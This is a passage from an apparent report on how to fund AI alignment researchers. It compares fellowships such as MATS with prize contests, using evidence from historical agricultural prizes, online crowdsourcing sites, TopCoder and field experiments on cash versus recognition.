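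A fellowship cost about $49,000 on average in 2008. At that price, the NIH spent between $1.1 million and $1.9 million for each additional person who went on to win a major grant. This calculation understates the benefits of the fellowships because it ignores the research fellows did in the meantime and counts only major grants, which are much harder to get than a job in the field. The rejected applicants also had doctorates and could often find another postdoctoral post. An alignment fellowship for people from outside the field may well have a larger effect, since it is easier for them to stay where they are.

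Heggeness and colleagues matched winners with similar applicants who had lost. They had hoped to compare applicants on either side of a cut-off, but there wasn't a clean one, because NIH staff weighed reviewers' scores against their institutes' priorities and passed over some applicants with better scores. A study of MATS would have the same difficulty, because mentors interview and rank applicants, and a matching process then takes account of both sides' preferences. An earlier study of NIH fellowships did use the cut-off, and found that winners published 20% more over the next five years.

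Other studies are less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian winners in medicine published no more than rejected applicants. Adding studies from other countries revealed a small effect, but it seemed to come from funders choosing people who were already productive. In the UK, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners later attracted more research money but overall did not produce more or better work. Among women, however, winners gained more citations and influence than those who lost.

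Early funding may matter partly because losing discourages people from competing again. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the threshold later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped competing. Comparing winners with near-misses could therefore make a fellowship look better than it is, because the gap between them reflects both the help it gave the winners and the discouragement it caused the losers. A field that wants more researchers should count that discouragement as a harm.

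However, *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one. The least determined of the unsuccessful applicants may have dropped out, leaving a stronger group, or failure may have spurred some people on. Together, these studies make it plausible that fellowships keep some people in research, but the effects are a few percentage points, far below the 75% or 80% that alignment programmes report for their alumni.

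### Too few mentors

MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, and MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so the programme can grow only as fast as busy researchers volunteer. Mentors were already in short supply when the AI Alignment Prize closed. One commenter called senior researchers the scarcest resource in the field at the time, and doubted that money would help, because every hour of mentoring is an hour not spent on research. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the prize's winners, offered about four hours a week but didn't know how to reach people who might want them.

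A contest uses much less of senior researchers' time. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week gives her 12 hours over a MATS programme. A judge could read 24 contest entries in that time, at half an hour each, though a fellow gets far more out of those hours than contest entrants do. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. At 12 hours each, they would need 24,000 to 30,000 hours of mentoring, or the full working year of 12 to 15 senior researchers. The field as a whole seems able to supply that, so the harder problem probably comes afterwards, when the same people need a supervisor every week for years.

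Programmes can support more people with the mentors they have. A mentor can take a team instead of one person, scientists from other fields can teach general skills such as project planning, and research managers can take over much of the routine support. Żurek notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, though people who can do the job are hard to find.

### What selectors miss

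Unlike contest judges, the people who select fellows have to guess who will do good work. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a senior researcher looked back on 60 junior researchers and compared early impressions of their promise with later ones. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two best performers had at first seemed below average. The senior researcher knew of all 60, so the comparison can't show how many good people nobody noticed.

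Large numbers of applications make careful reading harder. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard and to score many of the others. In the main technical track, research skills counted for half the score, and applicants whose experience was far from the mentors' subjects kept only 60% of their marks for those skills. This penalty is sensible if mentors need someone who can start at once, but it disadvantages the physicists and philosophers whom a young field might most want to attract.

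MATS looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, and it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. It also regularly accepts people who have been rejected several times before. Żurek suggests that programmes tell strong candidates they reject how close they came, and invite them straight to the interview stage of another fellowship. This would be kind and easy to do, but it would make the near-misses a poor comparison group, since many of them would then have had a fellowship too. A small contest could also help overlooked candidates by giving someone with an unusual background a piece of work to show the selectors.

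### Where the fellows go to work

Some people who worry about AI are also concerned that AI companies help train safety researchers. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work for Anthropic, and MATS draws many of its mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Donors who think these companies are creating the danger may not want to pay for their recruitment, particularly when the companies can pay for it themselves.

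OpenAI's programme drew a sharper version of this criticism. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Outside fellows who stay five months and can't see internal systems are a poor substitute for a permanent team with access to them.

The usual reply is that somebody has to make the companies' models safe, and that doing so requires access only the companies can give. Anthropic says its former fellows joined to work full-time on safety. A donor who finds this unconvincing can support grants to universities instead, though the companies have some influence there too. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic also backs it. It would help if programmes broke down their alumni figures by employer and role,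 so that donors could see how many people had moved from safety to building more capable models.

There may also be too few jobs of any kind. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and found that many organisations had money to hire but nobody to supervise a junior researcher, so they wanted people who could already work independently. Managers relied mostly on having worked with a candidate, or on a reference from someone they trusted, which helps explain why alumni value their mentors' references. Several thought a three-month project was too short to show whether a fellow could work independently.

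The managers also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it. The next cohorts of fellows will be looking for jobs in that market. If 2,250 people finish fellowships in a year and organisations can hire 500 more juniors, a fifth fellowship in the same city will mostly change which 500 are hired.

Fellowships can create some of the missing jobs. MATS alumni have founded more than 30 organisations and other initiatives, and MATS now has a track for aspiring founders. The programme's long extensions also give researchers more time to become independent. Even if fellowships placed nobody new, they would still save employers some of the work of finding good candidates. Żurek concludes that new programmes would be most useful if they trained more senior people, or people for posts that organisations can't fill, such as research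 managers and heads of operations.

### What the money buys

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure has probably risen since, because the stipend and computing budget for winter 2027 total $43,200, excluding housing. Anthropic's terms work out at about $125,000 per fellow, nearly half of it for computing. Alignment contests have paid roughly $600 to $1,700 per entry, so at first sight a fellow costs as much as dozens of entries.

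Most of that difference comes from how long people work. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks works 480 hours, at a cost of $85 an hour. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge paid perhaps $46 to $70 per hour of entrants' work, if one participant's hours were typical. The fellowship figure includes a desk, housing and computing but not the mentors' unpaid hours, and the contest figure excludes judging. For a funder who only wants hours of research, the two differ little in cost.

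However, ARC got perhaps 20 or 30 hours from each of many people, whereas MATS gets 480 hours of sustained work from each participant, on a problem that an experienced researcher helped to choose. A contest is a cheap way to find people who are good at a small, well-defined task, but probably nobody could run a serious experiment on a large model in 25 hours with no computing budget.

AI Safety Camp costs far less than either fellowship. Arb assumed about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, or $600 to $3,000 each, about the same as a contest entry. If 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, Arb's middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher. If the share were 1.6%, as in the survey, the cost would be between $37,000 and $187,000. Arb didn't assess how good the new researchers were.

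ARC paid out $274,000 in its contest. To match the camp's middle estimates of cost per person, the contest would have had to bring between 9 and 23 people into alignment who would not have joined the field otherwise. ARC could still look up where its entrants work now.

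## Do larger purses draw more entrants than medals, mission or project funding?

None of the alignment contests offered different rewards to comparable groups of people, so the best direct comparisons come from contests for farm machinery, translations and hospital improvements, and from a campaign to sell condoms in hair salons. In these contests, more prize money usually drew more entrants, but the number of entrants grew much more slowly than the money. Medals may do better than cash, but the evidence is weaker than commonly thought.

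### What a bigger purse brings

The longest record comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held a show nearly every year from 1839 to 1939. A year before each show it published a list of prizes, such as 25 sovereigns for the best drain plough. Its judges and engineers then tested the entries, some of them on a working farm. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, counted 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards over the century.

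They sorted the inventions into twelve categories, such as ploughs and dairy equipment. Within each category, they compared years when the Society offered more prize money with years when it offered less, after allowing for good and bad years across all categories and for gradual trends in each. Doubling the total prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants.

How the Society divided the money seems to have mattered more than how much there was. Doubling the number of cash awards, at the same average value, was associated with 23% more entrants, while doubling the average value was associated with slightly fewer. By these estimates, if a category with two £25 prizes attracted 20 entrants, four £25 prizes would attract about 25, but two £50 prizes would attract no more than 20.

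The size of a prize may still matter. Each prize was for a particular kind of machine, so a longer list of prizes gave more people something to enter. The Society also offered more money for the machines that most needed improvement. If those were the hardest to improve, fewer people may have been able to enter, which would hide some of the effect of a larger prize.

The same problem arises on Taskcn, a Chinese website where people offer a reward for a small job and choose the best submission. An early study of the site found little connection between the reward and the number of submissions, but also that better-paid tasks needed more skill. In *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by posting their own tasks and assigning the rewards at random. They posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks in June 2009, each with a reward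 of either 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). Each task stayed open for a week and had one winner. In 80 of the translation tasks, the researchers also posed as a user and submitted a good translation early, which other users could read.

| Average submissions per task | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, all submissions | 27 | 35 |
| Translation, valid submissions | 4 | 6 |
| Translation with a good early entry, all submissions | 25 | 35 |
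| Translation with a good early entry, valid submissions | 3 | 6 |
| Programming, all submissions | 4 | 6 |
| Programming, valid submissions | 3 | 5 |

If users were equally skilled and cared only about money, tripling the reward should have tripled the number of submissions, but it increased them by 30–50%. On translation tasks, the higher reward added about ten submissions, seven of which were machine translations or copies of other people's work. Vladimir Slepnev feared that a much larger AI Alignment Prize would attract roughly this kind of entry. But most submissions were worthless at the lower reward too. The number of valid ones grew at least as fast as the rest, so sponsors who tripled the reward got more good translations, though they also had more bad ones to read.

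Some of the extra submissions may have come from users who would otherwise have done a different task, since Taskcn lists dozens or hundreds of open tasks at a time. An alignment contest could likewise take its entrants from another alignment contest, which would add nothing to the field. Winners on Taskcn also earn reputation credits in proportion to the money they win, so the better-paid tasks offered more recognition as well as more cash.

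As a rough estimate from these results, multiplying the prize money by ten should raise a contest's entries from 100 to about 130 at the rate Brunt and colleagues found for the whole century, or to about 200 at the rate for translations on Taskcn. This assumes that the pattern continues far beyond $44, and it may not. A prize large enough to live on for several years could attract people who would ignore a small one, as supporters of very large prizes hope, but neither study included a prize that large.

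### Medals against money

The Society also awarded medals, and Brunt and colleagues conclude that these mattered more than money. Offering one more medal in a category was associated with 12% more entrants, and one more gold medal with 53% more. Medals were cheap, and by the later years the Society was short of funds and offered them more often than cash.

The gold-medal result is fragile, however. The Society seems to have offered extra cash in the categories where it offered gold medals, so some of the effect attributed to the medals may be due to the cash. When Brunt and colleagues allowed for the cash, the estimate fell from 53% to about 22% and was no longer statistically significant. The gold medal did remain significant with the cash included when they allowed for the previous year's total entries instead of treating each year separately. But the data set includes only 16 gold medals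 on offer, six of them for harvesting machinery, so a few unusually popular competitions could account for much of the effect.

It is also hard to know whether the prizes drew inventors' interest or followed it. If inventors were already excited about reaping machines, the Society might offer a medal for one, and entries would rise whether or not the medal had any effect. A change in the rules helps separate the two. By the mid-1850s the Society had more entries than it could test, so from 1856 to 1872 it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines. The first group was for tillage and drainage, the second for cultivating and harvesting crops, and the third for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Because the Society had fixed the order in advance, a category's turn was unlikely to coincide with a burst of invention that would have happened anyway.

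| What the Society added to a category | Change in entrants, 1839–1939 | Change in entrants, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | +7% | +12% |
| One more silver medal | +9% | −3%, not significant |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% |
| One more gold medal, after allowing for money | +22%, not significant | +11%, not significant |

The rotation years provide the best evidence of causation. In those years, cash had a larger effect than it did over the whole century, and that effect hardly changed when Brunt and colleagues accounted for medals. Silver medals had no detectable effect, and the very large effect of gold medals mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for cash.

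Medals did better than cash when Brunt and colleagues counted patents instead of entrants. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. They found no effect of either on patents over the whole century. Among patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign of the invention's value, an extra gold medal was associated with a 23% increase. This too lost significance after they controlled for cash.

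Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the prizes which machines were worth working on. If so, a sponsor who counted only entries would underestimate how much attention a prize had drawn to a neglected problem. But inventors may also have patented more because they were about to show their machines to rivals, or because they had held back their work until their category's turn came.

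A prize can also move inventors from one kind of machine to another without adding to the total. In the 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched categories to follow the prizes, and concluded that switching could not explain the increase. In the journal version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) write more cautiously that switching explains only part of the increase. A funder who wants to draw people into alignment from other subjects would count such switching as a success.

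*No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) compared cash with recognition in a randomised experiment. A public health organisation in Lusaka, Zambia, recruited hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and tell clients about preventing HIV. All the salons in each small area of the city got the same terms. Some hairdressers were volunteers, and others earned a small or a large share of the price of each pack. The rest earned a star for each pack they sold, which the organisation stamped on a large paper thermometer displayed in the salon. If they sold more than 216 packs in the year, they would also receive a certificate at a ceremony.

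| Reward for each pack sold | Average packs sold in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| 50 kwacha (about 1 cent) | 7.3 |
| 450 kwacha (about 9 cents) | 7.7 |
| A star on the thermometer | 14.4 |

Stars doubled sales, and neither cash payment had a detectable effect. The difference lasted all year, so it was not just novelty. The researchers also tested whether customers bought more because the thermometer caught their eye. They put similar thermometers in some of the other salons, with stars for the area's average sales instead of the hairdresser's own, and these had no effect.

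However, the average hairdresser on the larger payment sold 7.7 packs a year and so earned only about 3,500 kwacha (70 cents), little more than the price of one haircut. The researchers found some evidence that cash raised sales among the poorest hairdressers, to whom it was worth more. Their VoxEU summary, *No margin, no mission?*, points out that non-financial rewards can't replace money as people's main pay.

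The experiment also measured effort, not entry. The hairdressers learned what their reward would be only at the end of a day's training, and 97% of those who attended then joined, whatever reward they were offered. The organisers paid people 40,000 kwacha, the price of 13 haircuts, to attend the training, and 771 of the 981 hairdressers who received an invitation came. Everyone was offered the same payment, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have come for a star instead of cash.

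### Project funding and appeals to a mission

People who win a medal or a cash prize don't have to do anything more, but people who win a grant have a project to run. Blasco, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives for public goods inside organizations*, tested how much this matters at Massachusetts General Hospital's heart centre. The centre was holding a contest for ideas to improve its work, and all 1,237 doctors, nurses, technicians and administrators could enter. A proposal needed no more than about 300 words. Everyone got an email invitation, and the researchers chose the first line of each at random from four versions.

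| What the first line mentioned | Staff who got it | Staff who sent a proposal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a tablet computer | 312 | 23 | 7.4% |
| Improving the workplace | 307 | 16 | 5.2% |
| Improving patient care | 310 | 14 | 4.5% |
| Winning up to $20,000 to carry out the idea | 308 | 7 | 2.3% |

The tablet drew three times as many people as the project funding, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also drew more than the two appeals to the hospital's mission, but those differences were not statistically significant. Project funding drew fewer people than either appeal, though the evidence for this is borderline. The experiment is good evidence that a small personal prize can attract more people than a large project budget, and weak evidence that it attracts more than a good cause does.

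All four emails also said that winning ideas could get funding to put them into practice. Every group was therefore told about the funding, but the email and the contest website emphasised different things to each group. Staff who saw the $20,000 first may have thought about the work of spending it before they had an idea.

Interviews with staff support this. One senior leader said of the contest, "Ideation is fun. Adding more work to your busy schedule is hard". A grant obliges the winner to deliver the project and write a final report, the leader explained, and more people would probably enter if a team took over the winning idea and its author only had to advise. A nurse who had won the contest and led her own project thought the prospect of funding could scare people off because they would imagine being in charge of something worth $20,000. Many of the assistants and technicians had never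 managed a grant.

In the entry condition, the grant raised c, the cost of taking part, for anyone who might win. It added little to V, since the money was for the project and not the person. There were three tablets, each worth about $350, so if all 60 people who sent proposals had an equal chance, each could expect about $17.50. That is less than half an hour's pay for a typical staff member, who earned about $40 an hour. Blasco and colleagues conclude that people also counted the benefit of their ideas to colleagues and patients. Some may instead have overestimated their chances, or liked the thought of winning something.

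The lower bar doesn't seem to have let in worse ideas. Colleagues gave the proposals more than 12,000 ratings and managers scored them separately, and neither set of scores differed detectably between the incentive groups. The comparison is weakest for project funding, because only seven people in that group submitted a proposal.

Men were about four percentage points less likely than women to respond to the appeal about patient care, even among people with similar jobs. Blasco and colleagues suspect that men saw the task as women's work, though they did not test this. An appeal that alignment matters for humanity's future might also attract some people but not others, and a funder could not tell this from the total number of entries.

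This doesn't mean that researchers dislike grants. The hospital's winners would have had to run a project on top of their usual jobs, whereas a fellowship pays for the person's time and an academic grant often pays for assistants. Researchers are also used to applying for grants. A closer comparison is a busy lecturer in another field who has a promising idea about alignment but no time to pursue it. A budget without relief from teaching might look to her like the hospital's $20,000, and she might prefer a small prize for writing the idea down.

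### People with a better offer

The people a sponsor most wants may have more valuable uses for their work than entering it in a contest. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017) studied the Royal Society of Arts in London, which offered cash and medals from 1754 for inventions, farming improvements and works of art. Unlike the agricultural shows, the society refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent, so inventors had to choose between the prize and the exclusive right to sell their invention.

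Khan found that inventors with commercially valuable inventions usually chose a patent over a prize. For example, the Society voted to give John Morris, a Greenwich carpenter, 20 guineas for an improved window shutter, but he gave up the prize and patented the shutter. Fewer than 15% of the about 2,500 awards in her sample were for patentable inventions, partly because the Society gave many awards to artists, but even in manufacturing the share was only 37%. Inventors who had already taken out several patents tended to receive smaller cash prizes, which suggests they entered their less valuable work.

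Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered nearly 6,000 prizes and paid only about a third of them, in part because many had no claimants. In the 1760s it offered several hundred pounds for growing hemp in the American colonies, and nobody applied. A prize for ironmaking failed because only the owners of large ironworks could have won it, and they could gain far more by keeping a better method for themselves. Raising the sum sometimes helped. The Society increased its prize for marbled paper from £10 to £100 after potential applicants complained that the method was worth much more, and it then made several payments.

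The size of the prizes probably wasn't the only problem. Critics, including some of the Society's own members, accused its committees of favouritism, which may have kept applicants without connections away. Khan had records of winners but not of everyone who considered entering, so she had to use the winners to infer why others stayed away. In *Inventing Prizes*, a wider survey of Britain, France and the United States, Khan (2015) found similar weaknesses in other prize systems and suggested that they may be inherent in rewards that a committee administers.

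Few alignment researchers would patent a theory of how models acquire goals, but many could publish one, and a company might pay well for a monitoring tool. A contest that stopped entrants from publishing or selling their work would probably lose its best entrants first. The agricultural shows let inventors keep their patents and still compete for a medal, and about a fifth of the inventions entered were patented.

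Strong competition can also deter skilled entrants. When Liu and colleagues planted good translations on Taskcn, valid submissions fell by about 1.3 per task, although the total hardly changed. Experienced users, who had won at least 100 yuan before, were less likely to enter a task once a good solution was visible. People who pasted in machine translations kept entering because they risked little effort. Strong winning entries may have discouraged newcomers to the AI Alignment Prize in the same way. A sponsor could avoid some of this by keeping entries private until the deadline.

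### Why the results conflict

The size of the prize mattered on Taskcn but apparently not at the agricultural shows. Differences in method aside, the audience probably explains much of this. The shows attracted about 100,000 visitors in a typical year, many of whom might buy a plough, and makers used the Society's approval in their advertising. The prize money was about a third of the price of a single machine, and makers complained in 1848 that it did not cover their costs even when they won. On Taskcn, the only audience was the person who had posted the task and other users.

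Suppose a plough-maker has a one-in-ten chance of winning £20 and expects a win to bring £200 of extra profit. Entering is worth £22 to him on average, and doubling the prize raises this to £24, an increase of 9%. For a translator who gets nothing but the cash, doubling the prize doubles the value of entering. A larger purse should therefore make the most difference in contests that offer little else, such as an unknown alignment prize. It should matter less in a contest like ARC's, whose entrants also hoped for a job.

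The size of the reward is the obvious explanation for why cash failed in Zambia but worked on Taskcn, since nine cents is little incentive to sell condoms, though small sums do sometimes work. Ashraf and colleagues mention an experiment in which a $100 gift card, worth only about 0.1% of an assistant professor's salary, made academic referees finish their reports much sooner. In another, a lottery ticket worth about $4 raised blood donations by 12%. Referees and donors had one short, definite task, whereas the hairdressers had to repeatedly persuade customers to buy an unfamiliar product. A modest payment may be enough to get a busy researcher to read a paper or comment on a proposal, but not to change subject.

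The effect of recognition also depended on who received it and who saw it. In the NASA experiment, only the letter to managers had a clear effect. According to J-PAL, a research network that summarised the Zambian experiment, stars were more than twice as effective for hairdressers who cared about the cause, measured partly by their donations to an HIV charity. Stars also had a larger effect where more of the neighbouring salons were earning them, which suggests that hairdressers compared themselves with each other. An alignment award might therefore do more for a researcher whose department already has a few people working on the subject than for one whose colleagues have never heard of it.

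Nobody has yet randomly offered researchers either a large cash prize or a respected award before they decide whether to enter, which is the comparison an alignment funder most needs. The hospital's method would suit this test well, because changing the first line of an email costs almost nothing. But the hospital had only about 300 people in each group, too few to tell 7.4% from 4.5%. A funder would need to send each version to about 1,100 researchers to detect a difference of that size reliably.

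## Does the kind of reward change the quality of the work?

At the Boston hospital, the reward mentioned in an email changed how many staff sent proposals but had no detectable effect on how good the proposals were. But those proposals were only about 300 words long. A reward can affect quality more when the work takes days or months, by changing who competes, how many people compete and how hard they work.

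### The best of many attempts

Each extra entrant in a contest lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so people may try less hard. But the sponsor gets another attempt to choose from, and the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few.

Suppose an entry's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest and a highest possible score. The best of n entries then has an average score of

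lowest + (highest − lowest) × n/(n + 1)

If scores run from 0 to 100, the best of four entries averages 80 and the best of nine averages 90. On a routine problem, where every competent entrant scores between 40 and 60, the averages are 56 and 58. If having nine entrants discourages people and lowers every score by 5 points, the best of nine averages 85 in the first case and 53 on the routine problem.

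| Problem | Best of 4 | Best of 9, same effort | Best of 9, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: scores from 40 to 60 | 56 | 58 | 53 |
| Uncertain: scores from 0 to 100 | 80 | 90 | 85 |

The larger contest is worse for the routine problem and better for the uncertain one. The gain from extra entrants shrinks quickly. Going from 9 to 19 entrants on the uncertain problem adds only another 5 points, before accounting for any loss of effort.

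*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) found both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. Contestants had 75 minutes to write three programs, and software scored each program for correctness and speed. TopCoder split the several hundred entrants into "rooms" of up to 20, each with its own winner. Some registrants didn't turn up, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors, usually 15 to 20. The study compared 9,661 such contests on 645 problems, allowing for differences in the contestants' skill.

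| Effect of one more competitor | Average score in the room | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 points | −0.9, not significant |
| Problems from one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so these effects are small for one competitor but add up across five competitors. The gain of 2.2 points may be due to chance. The evidence that the two kinds of problem differ is stronger.

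One of the simpler problems was to work out how far a stack of playing cards can reach over the edge of a table. Anyone who knew the right mathematical series could solve it, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A harder problem, about passing strategy in three-a-side basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 programmers who opened it wrote a working program, and one contestant said that almost everybody had solved it differently.

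As with the basketball problem, nobody knows the best approach to alignment problems, which is an argument for letting many people try. But TopCoder could use software to check which of the 47 programs worked. If judges can't recognise the best entry, the sponsor loses much of the benefit of having more entries. Suppose a panel judging the uncertain problem above finds the best entry half the time and otherwise picks one at random. With four entrants, its choice averages 65 points. With nine less motivated entrants, it also averages 65, so the extra entries add reading without improving the result. A less reliable panel would do better with four entrants.

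The formula also assumes that entries are independent. If many entrants have the same idea, the contest has fewer independent attempts than entries. Most of the proposals in ARC's contest, for example, explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

Cash doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of competition. In TopCoder contests that offered no money, each extra competitor lowered the average score by 5.7 points, much as in the full sample. TopCoder's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance with or without a cash prize, and only about a third of the contests offered one. Contestants were also competing for a public skill rating, which companies such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring. An alignment contest could probably do without cash too if employers trusted its rankings as much, but no alignment contest has a rating system based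 on thousands of past results.

### Who does worse in a crowd

The effect of a larger contest on performance depends on the contestant's skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 TopCoder contestants in 755 contests with cash prizes. TopCoder had assigned people to rooms at random. When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled contestants did about as well as before, those in the middle did worse, and the best did better.

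The theory of contests predicts this. A weak contestant has almost no chance of winning, so a new rival changes little. Someone of middling ability already competes with many similar people, and another rival makes the effort less worthwhile. The strongest contestant is still the favourite but has to work a little harder to stay ahead. More than 95% of the observations came from people below the skill level at which extra rivals began to help.

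A funder who wants one excellent solution may be happy if only a few people improve, since they are the most likely to win. A funder who hopes to recruit from a contest has more reason to worry, because many future researchers would come from the middle-ranked entrants. Entrants in the AI Alignment Prize who stopped after seeing the winners' work may have been reacting in the same way.

In *Field evidence on individual behavior & performance in rank-order tournaments* (2012), Boudreau, Lakhani and colleagues studied how programmers performed against exceptionally strong rivals. Most did worse, seemingly because of errors in logic, with no sign of reduced effort. If strong rivals make contestants think less clearly, a larger prize may not help, because the contestants are already trying.

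TopCoder's contestants could see their rivals' names and skill ratings as they worked. Entrants in an alignment contest usually work alone for weeks and may not know who else is competing. Having many competitors might therefore harm their work less, and an organiser could help by not announcing the number of entries or the names of well-known entrants before the deadline.

### Choosing people and paying them

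A reward can improve work by making the same people try harder or by bringing in different people. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, separated the two effects in a ten-day contest for NASA. Entrants wrote algorithms to choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions, balancing weight and volume against the risk of having to bring a sick astronaut home.

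The researchers ranked about 1,000 TopCoder members by skill and paired each person with the next in the ranking. They let one member of each pair, picked at random, choose between competing alone and competing in a team of five. They put the other member into the same kind of competition without asking, so the two groups had the same skills but different preferences. Everyone competed in rooms of 20, and some rooms had $1,000 in prizes. People didn't know in advance whether their room would have a prize, so the money couldn't affect who joined.

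| Setting | Average hours, placed without being asked | Average hours, placed by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 6.6 | 14.9 |
| Competing in a team | 9.0 | 11.6 |

Among people competing alone, those who had chosen to do so worked more than twice as long as those who had not. The prize money added about nine hours per person, roughly as much as choice did. In a later paper on the people who competed alone, *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani report that choice also doubled the scores of their solutions, about the same effect as raising a room's prize from $0 to $1,000. Selecting people by skill had about a tenth as much effect as selecting them by their taste for competition.

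The money was well spent, because a $1,000 prize that adds nine hours for each of 20 people buys about 180 hours of work at less than $6 an hour. But asking people what they prefer costs almost nothing and produced nearly as many extra hours.

Preference alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. About half of the people asked preferred to compete alone, and the people who weren't asked presumably had similar tastes. If half of them had worked 14.9 hours, their group would have averaged about 7.5 hours even if the other half had done nothing. The group actually averaged 6.6 hours. The difference is small enough to be chance, but preference alone could explain the result only if the other half had done almost no work.

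Simply being asked may have motivated people, or they may have worked harder because everyone else in the room was keen to compete. Boudreau and Lakhani tested the first possibility on people who had said they were indifferent. They worked no longer than their partners who hadn't been asked, but the margin of error was nearly nine hours either way, as large as the effect itself.

Long hours also helped more on this task than they might in alignment research. Programmers could submit as many versions as they liked and get a score almost at once, so another evening's work could bring a visible improvement. A researcher studying how AI models acquire goals may spend an evening on an idea and not find out for a month that it is wrong.

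Still, the experiment is a good reason not to offer everyone the same terms. Over a third of the people asked wanted to work in a team, even though they belonged to a website known for individual competition. A funder could describe one alignment problem and let people enter alone, join a team or apply for a short grant. Some people who would do half-hearted work in a contest might do much better with colleagues.

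In *Cash or Non-Cash?*, Riedl, Füller and colleagues (2024) ran a contest to design products from waste materials, with prizes worth €1,000, €600 and €400. People who registered could choose between cash and a non-cash prize of the same value.

| Choice at registration | People | Share who then submitted a design |
|---|---|---|
| No choice made, so cash by default | 281 | 50% |
| Cash | 333 | 21% |
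| Short internship | 170 | 18% |
| Donation to charity | 171 | 6% |
| Design workshop | 127 | 5% |
| Party with friends | 123 | 1% |

Nearly half of the people who registered chose something other than cash, but most of them never submitted a design. Of the 259 people who did submit designs, only 49 (19%) had chosen a non-cash prize. Asking researchers what they would like to win could therefore mislead a funder about what would make them do the work. The internship was the exception, since people who chose it were almost as likely to submit a design as people who chose cash. This is consistent with ARC's contest, where job prospects were also important.

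The designs from people who chose non-cash prizes were better on average. Riedl and colleagues estimate that offering the choice improved quality by 11% compared with offering everyone cash. That estimate depends on a statistical model of who chose what, fitted to only 118 people. The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 221 people suggested ways to save water, and some could choose between $50 in cash and a $50 donation. Having a choice again led to better ideas, although people spent no more time on them.

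The benefit disappeared in another experiment with gig workers, who had little interest in anything but cash. People also put in less effort when the organiser was a company, and even less when a company offered a non-cash prize. An AI company that offers a donation or a certificate for safety research may get less effort from researchers than a charity would. Ordinary people could judge the ideas in all these contests reasonably well, and online workers judged the waste designs and water-saving ideas. But an alignment funder would need expert judges to find out whether choice improved the research.

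### People from other fields

Supporters of open contests hope that an outsider will see what specialists have missed. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock.

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) looked for the same pattern on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. It studied 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which the firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve. The average prize was about $30,000. On average, 241 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted a solution. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

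The researchers then asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the chance of winning by about 3.3%. The evidence for this is weak, because only 39 of the 320 people with usable answers had won, and the result became less certain when the researchers excluded team entries. Women won more often than men (7 of 32, compared with 32 of 288), which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment. With so few women in the survey, a few different results could change that difference a great deal.

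Winners reported spending about 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for non-winners, and nearly three-quarters had built on work that they or other people had already done. An outsider's advantage may be the ability to bring a finished method from another field. In one case, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem with principles from electromagnetism.

People who had read a problem were less likely to submit a solution when the prize was larger. The firms probably offered more for harder problems, so this doesn't show that money put people off. But a large prize may not be enough to make a difficult problem attractive to outsiders.

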